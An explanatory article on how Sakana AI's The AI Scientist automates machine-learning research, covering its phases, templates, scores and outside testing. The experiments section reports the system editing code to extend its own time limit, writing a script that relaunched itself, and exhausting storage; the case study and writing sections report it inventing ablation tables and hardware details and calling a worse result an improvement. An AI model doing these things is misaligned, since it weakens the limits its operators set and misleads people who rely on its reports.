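# How Sakana AI's The AI Scientist Automates the Research Pipeline

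## What The AI Scientist is and what it set out to automate

The AI Scientist is a software system that takes a research area within machine learning and produces a finished research paper on it as a PDF, with figures and references. Sakana AI, a machine-learning company in Tokyo, built it with researchers at the University of British Columbia (UBC), the Vector Institute in Toronto and the University of Oxford. The system proposes an idea, looks for earlier work on it, writes and runs the experiments, plots the results, drafts the text and scores the draft using a conference's review guidelines. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026), the project's article in *Nature*, describes two systems with this name. The 2024 version starts from a small working experiment that people have written, while the 2025 version writes its experiment code from scratch.

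Both versions use existing foundation models, large general-purpose AI models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o or Anthropic's Claude, rather than a new model for doing science. Most of the models in the system are language models. A language model generates text one token (roughly a word or part of a word) at a time by estimating p(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎; θ), the probability of the next token given all the tokens before it, where θ stands for the numbers the model learned in training. Program code and the source file of a scientific paper are both text, so the same kind of model can produce both.

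A language model by itself only returns text, but research also requires running programs and trying again when they crash. Developers therefore put the model in a loop in which ordinary software runs the model's code, adds the output or error message to the model's input, and calls the model again. A foundation model that runs in such a loop with access to tools is an agent. The AI Scientist consists largely of these loops, along with conventional code that sets their order and limits the number of attempts in each.

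### How people make a machine-learning paper

A machine learning project usually begins with a guess, for example that a small change would improve a popular method, or that the method fails under some condition nobody has examined. The researcher searches the literature for earlier attempts and then writes code, more often by modifying an existing program than by starting a new one.

The basic experiment is a training run. The program feeds data to a model, measures the model's error as a single number (the loss), adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024), the preprint that introduced the system, gives the classic small example of training a little transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on the works of Shakespeare, which takes only a few minutes. The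 model does not learn its hyperparameters, which are settings such as the size of each adjustment, so the researcher tunes them by trying several values.

A single training run is weak evidence that a change improved a model. Suppose a researcher makes two changes to the Shakespeare model and gets a loss of 1.46. That figure has to be compared with a baseline, which is the unmodified or established method under the same conditions. If the baseline reaches 1.50, the new version looks better, but the comparison doesn't show which of the two changes helped. To find out, the researcher can run an ablation study, which means removing one change, training again and seeing how much of the gain remains. The gain could also be due to chance, because training starts from random numbers and a different random seed gives a slightly different loss. If the baseline's loss varies between 1.45 and 1.55 across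 seeds, the new version may not be better at all. Careful researchers therefore repeat their runs and report a mean and a standard deviation.

The researcher then plots the results and writes the manuscript in LaTeX, a typesetting language that combines plain text with formatting commands. A compiler turns the file into a PDF, and conferences supply templates that set the layout.

Lu and colleagues chose the field, they explain in *Nature*, because all of this happens on a computer. An agent can start a training run with a line of code, whereas a chemistry agent would need a laboratory controlled by software. When a program crashes, it usually leaves an error message that the agent can use in its next attempt. In the 2024 preprint, Lu and colleagues argued that the same approach could work in biology or physics if experiments there could be adequately automated, which is a major condition.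 The Vector Institute, in *The AI Scientist* (2026), expects automation to reach fields with computer models or robotic laboratories next, and to take longer where the physical work is harder.

### Peer review and the ten-point score

Machine-learning researchers publish their most prestigious work at conferences, while other sciences mostly use journals. Two of the largest conferences are NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2022) describe that year's double-blind review process, in which authors and reviewers did not know each other's identities. Reviewers had four weeks to write their reports, and authors then had a week to respond. The reviewers next discussed the paper with an area chair, a more senior academic who oversees a group of submissions, writes a "metareview" that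 synthesizes the reports, and recommends acceptance or rejection.

The review form had scores from 1 to 4 for soundness, presentation and contribution, from 1 to 5 for the reviewer's confidence, and from 1 to 10 for the paper overall. The overall score matters most for The AI Scientist because its developers used it to grade the papers the system wrote.

| Overall score | Grade | What the grade means, in brief |
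|---|---|---|
| 10 | Award quality | Flawless, with groundbreaking impact and exceptionally strong evaluation |
| 9 | Very strong accept | Flawless, groundbreaking in at least one area of AI |
| 8 | Strong accept | Technically strong, with novel ideas and excellent impact |
| 7 | Accept | Solid, with high impact on at least one sub-area |
| 6 | Weak accept | Solid, moderate-to-high impact, no major concerns |
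| 5 | Borderline accept | Solid, and the case for acceptance is slightly the stronger |
| 4 | Borderline reject | Solid, but the case for rejection is slightly the stronger |
| 3 | Reject | For instance, technical flaws or weak evaluation |
| 2 | Strong reject | For instance, major technical flaws or poor evaluation |
| 1 | Very strong reject | For instance, trivial results or ignored ethical problems |

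The average accepted NeurIPS paper scores around 6, according to the 2024 preprint, so a 5 is below the typical accepted paper even though its label leans towards acceptance. NeurIPS moved to a six-point scale in 2025, but the Automated Reviewer, the part of The AI Scientist that grades papers, follows the 2022 guidelines and uses the older scale.

Conferences also host workshops, which are smaller meetings on a particular theme with their own reviewers and lower standards for acceptance. At ICLR in 2025, the main conference accepted 32% of submissions, while the workshop "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" accepted 70%. The workshop invited papers on the limitations of deep learning and on ideas that had not worked. Its reviewers, not the main conference's, gave passing scores to a paper from the 2025 version of The AI Scientist.

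### What earlier systems left to people

Researchers have tried to automate discovery since the early years of artificial intelligence. In the 1960s a group at Stanford began work on DENDRAL, a program that used rules from chemistry to help chemists identify unknown organic molecules from their mass spectra. *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (Lenat, 1977) described the Automated Mathematician, a program that started from elementary concepts of set theory, such as the union of two sets. Within an hour it rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts and theorems, including the natural numbers and the theorem that every whole number above 1 factors into primes in only one way.

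Both programs searched a space that people had defined, as did most later systems, including the much more powerful ones that predict the shapes of proteins or propose new materials. The 2024 preprint attributes their success to tight restriction, with researchers picking a well-understood domain, fixing its parameters in advance and letting the machine search inside it. Similar systems in machine learning tuned hyperparameters or tried network designs within a hand-made list of options. People still chose the question, decided what would count as a better answer, interpreted the outcome and wrote the paper.

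By 2024, language models could suggest hypotheses, draft literature reviews and write experiment code. But these were separate tasks, and a researcher had to carry the output of each step into the next and discard what was wrong. Sakana AI designed The AI Scientist to work without that researcher. This is harder than automating a single step, because a mistake in the code can affect the figures and then the conclusions unless a later part of the system catches it.

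### The four phases

The two versions share a sequence of four phases.

The user names a subfield of machine learning, and a language model proposes a research idea in it, with a title, an explanation of why the idea is interesting and a plan for testing it. The software stores each proposal in an archive and includes the archive in the next request, so the model can vary or extend earlier ideas. The system also searches Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, and drops any idea too similar to published work.

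**Experiments.** A model turns the plan into code, and the surrounding software runs it. If the code fails, the software sends the error message back to a model, which tries to fix the code. If the code succeeds, the system records the results and writes notes on them in an experiment journal. The two versions differ most in this phase. The 2024 version starts with a code template, a small experiment that people wrote, and works through a short list of modifications one at a time. The 2025 version writes the starting script itself, then tries many variants in parallel, building a tree of attempts in which each branch repairs or improves an earlier one. It ends with ablation studies.

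In the write-up phase, a model writes the paper in a conference's LaTeX format, using the experimental notes and plots from the second phase as its main evidence. The model can fill gaps in that evidence with plausible inventions. To find citations, the system searches Semantic Scholar over up to 20 rounds and generates a reason for including each reference, which then guides the surrounding text. In their *Nature* article, Lu and colleagues list hallucinations, such as inaccurate citations, among the common failures.

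**Review.** The Automated Reviewer generates five separate reviews of the finished PDF, following the NeurIPS guidelines. Another model call, in the role of area chair, merges them into one accept-or-reject decision. The 2024 preprint counted only the first three phases as The AI Scientist and treated review as an evaluation done afterwards. The *Nature* article counts review as the fourth phase.

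The original plan was to add finished papers and their reviews to an archive so that new ideas could build on them, much as scientists build on one another's publications. In the runs that the 2024 preprint reports, the team instead generated ideas without waiting for reviews, so that many papers could proceed at once. It noticed no drop in the average score, but those runs tested only the production of individual papers, not the cumulative process. Jeff Clune, who leads the UBC side of the project, still holds to the cumulative goal. In UBC Computer Science's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research*, he speaks of whole communities of AI agents whose discoveries build on earlier ones.

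### Versions, names and dates

The project has produced several papers with similar titles and overlapping authors, and the names of the systems have shifted along the way.

The August 2024 preprint introduced the system as The AI Scientist. It covered three areas of machine learning and reported a cost of less than $15 per paper. In April 2025, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) presented The AI Scientist-v2, and the original became known as v1. They criticized v1 because a person had to write a new code template for every new topic. They also found that its research was short-sighted because it ran experiments in a single sequence, each building directly on the one before.

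*Nature* received the article in July 2025, accepted it in February 2026 and published it online on 25 March 2026. The article presents v1 as the "template-based" mode of The AI Scientist and v2 as the "template-free" mode. When Sakana AI announced the publication, it said the article consolidated a year and a half of work and added new results on how the quality of the system's papers changes as the underlying models improve. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a preprint of the article, reports the same research with a different author order and slightly different wording.

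In October 2026, *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) presented a successor built from coding agents. Its code repository is named AI-Scientist-v3. The *Nature* article does not cover this successor, and the article's results come from an earlier generation of models. The newest models in its comparison, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5, date from 2025 and were already most of a year old when the article appeared in print.

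## The 2024 version: extending an experiment that people wrote

The template-based version of The AI Scientist proposes changes to a small working experiment, tests them and writes a paper about the results. Conventional code launches the experiments and calls a language model whenever a step needs text, program code or a judgment.

In 2024, Lu and colleagues tried the system with four language models: Claude Sonnet 3.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek Coder and Llama 3.1 405B. In each run, one model produced the ideas, code and text. The same limits applied to all four models.

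| Step | Limit set in the code | What the model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Revising an idea | 3 rounds | What to change, and whether to stop early |
| Searching for earlier work | 10 rounds | The search queries, and whether the idea is novel |
| Experiments per idea | 5 | What each experiment changes, and whether to use all five |
| Repairs after an error | 4 per experiment | How to fix the code |
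| Running time per experiment | 7,200 seconds | How much computation to attempt |
| Running time of the plotting script | 600 seconds | Which results to show, and how |
| Searching for citations | 20 rounds | Which papers to cite, where and why |
| Repairing the LaTeX file | 5 rounds | How to fix each error |

Most of these limits cap the time and money the system can spend on one idea. Without them, a model that could not fix a bug might keep trying indefinitely.

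### What people supply

A template is a folder of files. In the README for the public code, Lu and colleagues list five that every template needs:

- `experiment.py`, the program that trains a model and saves the results
- `plot.py`, which draws figures from the saved results
- `prompt.json`, which describes the research area to the language model
- `seed_ideas.json`, which holds one or two example ideas, such as changing the learning rate
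- `latex/template.tex`, a nearly empty paper with section headings, formatting and a few references

Before the first run, the user runs the unmodified training script once. The results go into a folder named `run_0` and serve as the baseline for every later comparison. The user has to repeat this on each new computer, because otherwise a difference in running time could come from the hardware rather than the idea.

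Anyone can write a new template if its file names and the format of its saved results match those of the existing templates. The conventional code relies on both to find the numbers and pass them to the model. Users have contributed templates on subjects including infectious disease, earthquake prediction and quantum chemistry.

The template determines much of the research in advance. People choose the data, the baseline method and the initial measure of success, and the instructions to the model rule out additional datasets. The model can still rewrite any part of the script, and it often added measurements and figures that were not in the template. In a walk-through from Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking machine-learning experiments, the author had the impression that specific seed ideas and complete starting code become more important as a run goes on.

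### The three templates

In its 2024 announcement, Sakana AI suggested open-source code from earlier research as a starting point. The team built its own three templates from such code and kept the experiments small to save computing time.

**Small diffusion models.** A diffusion model generates data, most famously images, by removing noise step by step. In this template the data are points on a plane that form a circle, a line, two crescents or a dinosaur. Yamada and colleagues print the whole script in the supplement to their 2026 article. During training it takes a real point x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

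xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

Here t is one of 100 noise levels, and ᾱₜ falls as t rises, so higher levels contain more noise. A small neural network receives xₜ and t and estimates the noise. Training reduces the squared error of that estimate, ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t)‖², where θ is the network's parameters. To generate new points, the script starts from random noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each step.

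The script then measures how closely the generated points resemble the real ones by estimating the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p‖q) = ∫ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)] dx

Here p is the distribution of the real points and q is the distribution of the generated ones. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match, so lower is better. The experiment is tiny by the field's standards. In one run, the baseline trained for about 37 seconds on each shape. Lu and colleagues chose it partly because researchers have studied diffusion on such simple data much less than on images, which leaves more room for new ideas.

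**Small language models.** This template comes from NanoGPT, Andrej Karpathy's compact program for training transformers. It trains a small model to predict the next character in the works of Shakespeare and in two standard datasets of Wikipedia text, enwik8 and text8. The script repeats the Shakespeare training with three random seeds but trains only once on each of the other two datasets, so a small gain there could easily be due to chance. Improvements are hard to find because people have already optimized this task heavily.

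**Grokking** is a delayed form of learning. A network first memorizes its training examples while failing on new ones, then suddenly begins to get the new ones right, long after its training error has stopped falling. Nobody fully understands why. The template trains a transformer on four small synthetic datasets, mostly of modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock (modulo 7, 5 + 4 = 2). For each dataset, it runs three random seeds and records how many training steps the network takes to reach perfect accuracy on examples it has not trained on. This template suits open questions, such as what makes grokking happen sooner, better than the other two templates, where the obvious aim is to improve a score.

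### Growing an archive of ideas

For each new idea, the software prompts the model to act as an "ambitious AI PhD student" who wants to publish a significant paper. The prompt includes the description of the research area, the complete training script and all the ideas so far. The new idea should be one that the model can test with this code and that matters beyond the particular dataset or model being studied.

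The model first writes out its reasoning, including how the new idea differs from the earlier ones. It then returns the idea in JSON, a text format with named fields that software can read. The fields are a short name, a title, an outline of the experiment and ratings from 1 to 10 for interestingness, feasibility and novelty. The outline often names the functions in the script that have to change. The model can then revise the idea, within a limit of three rounds. This gives it a chance to catch an obvious flaw without spending too much on a proposal that may never run.

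The idea of a growing archive comes from evolutionary computation. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, makes random changes to them (mutations) and retains the more successful results. Lu and colleagues use the language model to make the mutations. Its changes are not random in the same way, because the model was trained on a great deal of human writing about what researchers find interesting.

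They also drew on research into open-endedness, the study of processes that keep producing new and different things instead of converging on a single best answer. They cite a 2015 algorithm by Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune that preserves variety by storing the best solution it has found of each kind. The AI Scientist's archive is simpler, and doesn't sort ideas into kinds or replace weak ideas with better ones. Since the 2024 runs did not wait for reviews of finished papers, the model also had no evidence about which earlier ideas had worked. The archive therefore encouraged variety but did little to guide the model towards better ideas.

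The supplement by Yamada and colleagues lists a seed idea for the grokking template and the 50 ideas that Claude Sonnet 3.5 added to it. The table shows a few of these ideas, with the model's ratings for interestingness (I), feasibility (F) and novelty (N). The last column gives the result of the later literature search.

| Idea | Proposal | I | F | N | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | Increase the batch size during training | 6 | 4 | 4 | Novel |
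| 1 | Vary the size of the network | 8 | 7 | 7 | Novel |
| 9 | Compare ways of setting the network's initial weights | 9 | 9 | 8 | Novel |
| 14 | Train on simple sums, then test on combinations of them | 9 | 6 | 9 | Novel |
| 15 | Track mutual information during training | 9 | 6 | 9 | Novel |
| 20 | Look for small subnetworks that can learn the task alone | 9 | 8 | 8 | Not novel |
| 43 | Treat grokking as a phase transition, as in physics | 9 | 8 | 9 | Not novel |
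| 46 | Track mutual information with a different estimator | 9 | 8 | 8 | Novel |
| 47 | Look for small subnetworks again | 9 | 9 | 8 | Not novel |

The first ideas stay close to the seed. They change one ordinary setting, such as the size of the network or the method that adjusts its weights, and measure when grokking occurs. Many later ideas involve studying the inside of the network instead. Idea 15, for example, is to measure the mutual information between the network's internal state and its answers, which is how much one reveals about the other, and see whether it rises sharply when grokking occurs. The plans also get longer. Idea 1 is a simple comparison of network sizes, while idea 50 has nine numbered steps for testing whether a network that has mastered harder sums forgets the easier ones.

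By the end, though, the model was repeating itself. Idea 46 has the same short name as idea 15 and addresses nearly the same question, and idea 47 repeats idea 20. This happened even though both earlier ideas were in the archive and the instructions called for something different each time. Lu and colleagues also found very similar ideas across separate runs, and even across different models.

The ratings give little basis for choosing between the ideas. Claude gave 48 of its 50 ideas a 9 for interestingness and the other two an 8, despite an instruction to be "cautious and realistic". Lu and colleagues acknowledge that language models tend to overrate their own ideas. The published procedure sets no minimum rating, so whether an idea proceeds depends on the next step.

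### Checking an idea against published work

For the novelty check, the same model receives one idea, the training script, and an instruction to be a "harsh critic for novelty". It can search Semantic Scholar for overlapping work.

In each round, the model writes its reasoning and a search query. The software sends the query to Semantic Scholar and returns the top ten results with their abstracts. The model can then try another query or output a decision in a fixed phrase that the software can recognize. An idea counts as novel if the model has searched enough without finding a paper that overlaps significantly with it, and as not novel if it has found one. The software discards ideas that fail this check.

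With ten rounds, the model can rephrase a query that returned nothing useful or follow up a promising result. It has no results to read in the first round, so it reads at most 90 abstracts before it decides, and it never reads a full paper.

Yamada and colleagues write in *Nature* that the system discards ideas with "high semantic similarity" to existing work. The model judges similarity by comparing the idea with the abstracts, and its instructions contain no numerical measure or cutoff. Because each model judges its own proposals, Lu and colleagues caution against comparing how many "novel" ideas different models produced.

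The search also favors papers that the model already knows from its training, because the instructions advise it that a query works best if it can recall a paper's exact title or its authors' names. A recent paper, or one that describes the same idea in other words, is harder to find. Papoyan (2025) reports in *AI Scientist in Practice* that, in an outside test of the system, the check accepted familiar ideas as new, such as micro-batching (splitting each batch of training data into smaller pieces). Papoyan blames the reliance on plain keyword search.

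The check did stop some ideas that the model had rated as highly original. Claude gave idea 43 a 9 for novelty, then searched and decided that somebody had already done it. The check doesn't catch duplicates within the archive, because it compares each idea only with published papers, so ideas 15 and 46 could both pass. According to the README, users who have trouble with Semantic Scholar can skip the check.

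### Running the experiments

The template-based version does all its programming through Aider, an open-source coding assistant by Paul Gauthier. Aider sends a language model a request along with the contents of the relevant files. The model replies with the lines to change and their replacements, and Aider makes the substitutions. This suits a system that modifies existing code, because the model doesn't have to rewrite the whole program for every small change.

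In 2024, Aider solved only 18.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from software projects on GitHub, even with the best models available. The templates are much easier to work with than most of those projects because each is a small experiment in a few self-contained files.

At the start of this phase, the model receives the idea, the baseline results and a request to plan up to five experiments. If the idea is to test different values of a setting, for example, the model has to list the value for each run. Aider then edits `experiment.py` for the first item on the list, and the conventional code runs it with a command in which only the output folder changes between runs (`run_1`, `run_2` and so on). The model may not add options to the command, so every change has to be in the script. The software keeps a copy of the files from each run so people can check later what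 produced a given result.

When a run succeeds, the software returns the numbers to the model and prompts it to take notes. The model can then revise its plan before it writes the next experiment. For one idea based on the diffusion template, for example, the model proposed a network with two branches, one for the overall shape of the data and one for local detail. Its first experiment gave the branches equal weight. In the second, the network learned the weights and varied them with the noise level, and a later experiment used a larger component to calculate them. Lu and colleagues were impressed by how the model adjusted its code after weak early results.

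If a run crashes, Aider can try up to four times to repair the code. Many bugs, such as a misspelled name or an array of the wrong size, need only one correction. If several repairs fail, the model probably can't implement the idea.

A run that exceeds two hours also counts as a failure. The software stops it and prompts Aider for a version that can finish in time. Five experiments with four repairs each could still take 50 hours, but a batch of about fifty ideas took around 12 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly two chip-hours per idea. The software can run several ideas at once on different chips, but the experiments for each idea run one after another.

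The limit of five experiments also makes it hard to test a new method well. A good test might need several random seeds, an ablation study and a comparison with a baseline of the same size, and five runs rarely cover all of these. Lu and colleagues concede that the results often fall short of the rigor of a normal conference paper, and they attribute the limit to what they could afford.

These limits were also nearly the only restraint on the model's code. When some experiments took too long, the model tried to extend the time limit in the code instead of making the experiment faster. In another run, it wrote a script that kept launching new copies of itself until somebody stopped it by hand. A third script saved the network's state after every training step and filled nearly a terabyte of storage. The model need not have intended to escape control to do any of this. It can get rid of a time-limit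 error by changing either the experiment or the limit. Lu and colleagues recommend limiting storage and internet access and running the system in a container, which restricts its access to the rest of the computer.

The same freedom was sometimes useful. The team had forgotten to create the output folder in the grokking template, and the model fixed the error in every run that produced a paper.

### The journal and the figures

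The experiment journal is a plain-text file, `notes.txt`, which the model also uses to plan the next run. The manuscript is based mainly on these notes, so if the model misinterprets a result in them, the mistake can end up in the manuscript even when the saved numbers are correct.

After the last experiment, Aider edits `plot.py` to produce the figures. The script lists runs with their labels and draws only those runs, so the model's edits determine which results readers will see. Its time limit is 600 seconds, much shorter than the limit for experiments, because it only has to draw saved results.

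The model then adds each figure's file name and a description of the figure to the journal. The 2024 system worked only with text, so the model could not process the images and had to infer their appearance from the data and the plotting code. It could not detect that a label covered part of a curve, or that a figure was unreadable.

### Writing the paper

Aider also writes the manuscript, editing the LaTeX file the same way it edits code. It fills in the introduction, background, methods, experimental setup, results and conclusion, in that order. For each section, the model receives brief advice based on a popular guide to writing machine-learning papers. It also receives the sections it has already written, which helps keep terms and claims consistent. Before each paragraph, it writes a short plan as a LaTeX comment, which does not appear in the PDF. After drafting a section, it revises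 it once.

The instructions require the model to use only real results from the journal and the figures. An early version told the model always to include confidence intervals and ablation studies. When it had not run the experiments for these, it sometimes invented an entire table of ablation results, so Lu and colleagues explicitly told it to report only what it had directly observed. This is still only an instruction, and no conventional code compares the numbers in the paper with the saved results.

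The model leaves out citations at first and writes only an outline of the related work section. Once the rest of the draft exists, it searches Semantic Scholar again for papers to compare with its own work and for sources that other sections need. For each citation, the model writes down why it is needed and where it belongs, and Aider edits the text accordingly, so each reference has a purpose. The search has twice as many rounds as the novelty check because a paper needs many references, while a single overlapping paper is enough to reject an idea.

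The software automatically copies the details of each selected paper into the bibliography. This prevents the model from inventing plausible references, a common error of language models. It doesn't ensure that a cited paper supports the sentence that cites it, or that the model has found the most relevant work.

The first draft is often wordy and repetitive, so the model revises it once more, section by section, to remove duplication and tighten the argument. The software then compiles the LaTeX file, runs a linter (a program that looks for mistakes in the source text), and returns any errors to Aider for up to five rounds of repair. A single missing bracket can prevent LaTeX from producing a PDF. GPT-4o in particular often wrote LaTeX that did not compile, so some of its successful experiments never became papers. The Automated Reviewer scored the papers that did compile.

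## What the 2024 version produced, and what outside testers found

In 2024, the team ran four language models on each of three templates, and these twelve runs produced 269 papers that compiled. Lu and colleagues chose one paper, written by Claude Sonnet 3.5 from the diffusion template, for a detailed case study. They present it as representative of the system's strengths and weaknesses.

### One paper, from idea to PDF

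Claude proposed "Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising" in the sixth round of idea generation. It rated the idea 9 for interestingness and 8 for both feasibility and novelty, then searched Semantic Scholar and found nothing too similar. A model that generates points in the shape of a dinosaur has to get both the overall outline and the small features right, and the template uses one network for everything. To address this, the idea uses a "global" network for the outline, a "local" network for the detail, and a third, smaller network to set the balance between them.

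In the template, ε_θ(xₜ, t) is the network's estimate of the noise in a point xₜ at noise level t. In the new design, this estimate is a weighted average:

ε_θ(xₜ, t) = w₁(t) · ε_global(xₜ, t) + w₂(t) · ε_local(xₜᵘᵖ, t)

The weights w₁ and w₂ are positive and add up to 1. They depend on the noise level, so the network can favor one branch early in the denoising process and the other later. The global branch receives the point itself. The local branch receives an "upscaled" version of it:

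xₜᵘᵖ = W xₜ + b

Here W is a 4 × 2 matrix and b is a list of four numbers, and the network learns both during training. The upscaling turns the point's two coordinates into four numbers, which should help the local branch capture fine detail.

The code instead calculates all four numbers but passes only the first two to the local branch, so the upscaling layer just replaces two coordinates with two different ones. Even a correct version would have been a weak basis for the idea, because W and b only recombine the original coordinates and cannot add detail.

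This bug does not crash the program, so the system's cycle of error messages and repairs could not catch it. It also does not show in the PDF, where Claude describes the four-number version in correct notation. To find it, a reader has to compare the paper with the code in the 2024 preprint. Yamada and colleagues describe the same bug in their 2026 supplement, but in the code they print there, the layer produces 256 numbers and the local branch uses all of them.

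The new network nevertheless did better than the baseline on the dinosaur, where the estimated KL divergence (lower is better) fell from 0.989 to 0.862, a reduction of 12.8%. On the two crescents, the divergence rose from 0.090 to 0.093, but Claude reported this as a "3.3% improvement". Claude also wrote in the introduction that sample quality had improved consistently on all the datasets.

Neither change is easy to interpret. The template trains only once on each shape, so the results don't show how much the divergence varies by chance, and the small difference on the crescents could easily be noise. The new design is also roughly twice the size of the baseline, since it contains two networks of the original kind. A fair test would include a single network of the same total size.

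Lu and colleagues doubt Claude's explanation for the gain. They think the design works as a mixture of experts, a common arrangement of several subnetworks in which another component sets how much each contributes. The weights did change with the noise level, which suggests that the two branches had learned different roles, but the experiments don't show that one handled outline and the other detail. Lu and colleagues would have advised a student who wrote this paper to study mixtures of experts next. They compare the system to an early-stage researcher who can carry out an idea competently but may not know enough to explain why it worked.

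Lu and colleagues checked the numbers in the main results table against the experiment logs and found that Claude had reported them accurately, rounding every long decimal correctly to three places. But Claude invented some details it had no record of. It wrote that the experiments ran on Nvidia V100 chips, when they had run on H100s, and it guessed the version of PyTorch, the software library used to train the networks. Papers in this field usually report such details, so a language model will tend to supply them even when it has no record of them.

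Other flaws were easier to spot. Claude called one variant "Run 2", a label from the logs that means nothing to a reader, and reported every intermediate experiment instead of the final comparison. The bibliography had only nine entries, though two were highly relevant. But Claude also designed a new figure showing how the weights change during denoising, and acknowledged that the method needs more computation.

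The 2024 automated reviewer, which used GPT-4o, gave the paper a 5 and recommended rejection. It reasonably objected to the simple datasets, the computation required and the thin theoretical justification, but it did not find the bug. Lu and colleagues give it partial credit for asking how the upscaling affects the local branch, but the review they print contains no such question. It does contain a question about types of "aggregators", which do not appear in the paper's description of its method.

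### How many ideas became papers

The twelve runs started with 616 ideas, including the seed ideas, and 44% of them became papers. The table combines the results Yamada and colleagues report for each template. Each cell gives the number of papers that compiled, with their mean and highest Automated Reviewer scores in brackets, on the ten-point NeurIPS scale.

| Model | Diffusion | Language models | Grokking | Papers from 154 ideas |
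|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 37 (2.97, 4) | 19 (2.89, 3) | 25 (3.4, 5) | 81 (53%) |
| GPT-4o | 16 (2.81, 3) | 15 (2.60, 3) | 12 (2.67, 3) | 43 (28%) |
| DeepSeek Coder | 28 (2.61, 3) | 19 (2.63, 3) | 32 (2.81, 4) | 79 (51%) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 20 (1.3, 2) | 19 (1.16, 2) | 27 (1.11, 2) | 66 (43%) |

The 2024 preprint shows where the other ideas dropped out. The models judged 515 of the 616 ideas to be novel, which removed 101. The experiments removed another 198, leaving 317, and the writing stage removed 27, leaving 290 finished papers. The later supplement counts 21 fewer papers.

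The experiments were therefore the main obstacle. According to Lu and colleagues, the models often had creative ideas that were too difficult for them to program. DeepSeek Coder also often failed to write its edits in the format that Aider, the coding assistant, could read. Even so, it completed experiments for 74% of its "novel" ideas, compared with 57% for Claude. DeepSeek may have proposed easier experiments, but the published figures are not enough to tell.

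Almost all the papers lost at the writing stage were GPT-4o's. It completed the experiments for 69 ideas but produced only 45 papers, mainly because its LaTeX files would not compile. Claude and Llama lost none at this stage. Even when they compiled, papers by DeepSeek and Llama often lacked whole sections or results.

### What the scores mean

Claude's papers averaged about 3.1 across the three templates, which corresponds to "reject". GPT-4o's and DeepSeek's both averaged 2.7, while Llama's averaged 1.2, close to the lowest possible score. Lu and colleagues read papers themselves and also ranked Claude's first and GPT-4o's second.

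These averages include only the papers that compiled, so a model that finished a few good papers and failed on everything else would still have a high average. Comparing the models therefore also requires the number of papers each one finished. GPT-4o and DeepSeek, for example, wrote papers of about the same average quality, but DeepSeek finished nearly twice as many.

The maximum score in a run measures how good the best paper would be if someone could pick it out, and it tends to rise with the number of attempts. The highest score in any run was a 5, or "borderline accept", for a Claude paper on grokking. That is about a point below the average accepted NeurIPS paper. Yamada and colleagues regard a 4 on this scale as roughly borderline for a workshop. Only three of the twelve runs produced a paper that scored 4 or higher, and none of the three used the language-model template, where people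 had already found most of the easy improvements.

The scores in the 2024 preprint were mostly higher than the 2026 scores. Claude's diffusion papers averaged 3.82 in the preprint, with a maximum of 6, and its language-model papers averaged 4.05. According to the preprint's abstract, the system can produce papers that the automated reviewer scores above a top conference's acceptance threshold. That threshold was 6, and only Claude's diffusion run produced a paper that scored that high. The 2026 scores come from a newer reviewer based on OpenAI's o4-mini, which gave no paper from the template-based version a 6.

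### What the selected papers found

Lu and colleagues published ten papers as highlights, with scores from 3 to 5 under the 2024 reviewer. Several of the sounder ones compare a few settings on the grokking template, which already measures how long a network takes to generalize. One paper tested ways of setting a network's initial weights and found that two of them, Xavier and orthogonal initialization, led to grokking much sooner than the widely used default. Another paper sped up grokking by adding copies of the training examples with the two numbers in a sum swapped or made negative. Lu and colleagues did not find that surprising, since such examples often help a network generalize, but they thought the experiments were mostly well done. The paper had no related work section.

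Papers that introduced a new component were harder to trust. "StyleFusion" added a small adapter to each layer of a language model, meant to adjust the text to different writing styles. It got strong results, but the training code appeared to assign the style labels at random at every step, so the adapter had no real styles to learn from. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model improved only because it had more parameters.

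Another paper used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method, to adjust the learning rate during training. The program received a reward whenever the model's error on held-out data fell. Lu and colleagues considered this simple form of Q-learning unsuitable because the effect of a given learning rate keeps changing as training proceeds, and they could not explain why it worked.

In a few experiments with the language-model template, the results were wrong for a more basic reason. The new code accidentally gave the network information about the later characters it was supposed to predict. A component that averages over a whole passage, for example, would have this effect. The network then gets an excellent score but would be useless for writing new text, where the later characters do not exist yet. Lu and colleagues call this a form of cheating, though a programming mistake is enough to cause it.

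They also found errors in the analysis. The models sometimes misjudged which of two numbers was larger. In other cases, a model changed how the loss was calculated and then compared the new loss with the baseline's as if they were on the same scale.

Lu and colleagues therefore advise against taking the papers at face value. They suggest using them as hints about ideas worth pursuing, and checking the code by hand before trusting any result. Automation saves less work if a person still has to do this checking. In the dual-scale paper, that person had to know enough about diffusion models to notice that two of four numbers were missing.

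### An independent test

All of these results come from the system's developers, who also wrote the templates. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested the system on a template of their own. Baumgart, a third-year computer science student with strong Python skills but only basic knowledge of machine learning, did all the setup and programming. Installation took about five hours and writing the template took another fifteen.

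Their subject was "green" recommender systems, which aim to suggest films or products while using less energy. The template trained a simple method called FunkSVD on MovieLens-100k, a standard set of film ratings. FunkSVD describes each user and each film with a short list of numbers and combines the two lists to predict a rating. The measure of success was the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings, where lower is better. The experiments were small enough to run without a graphics chip, and the language model was GPT-4o.

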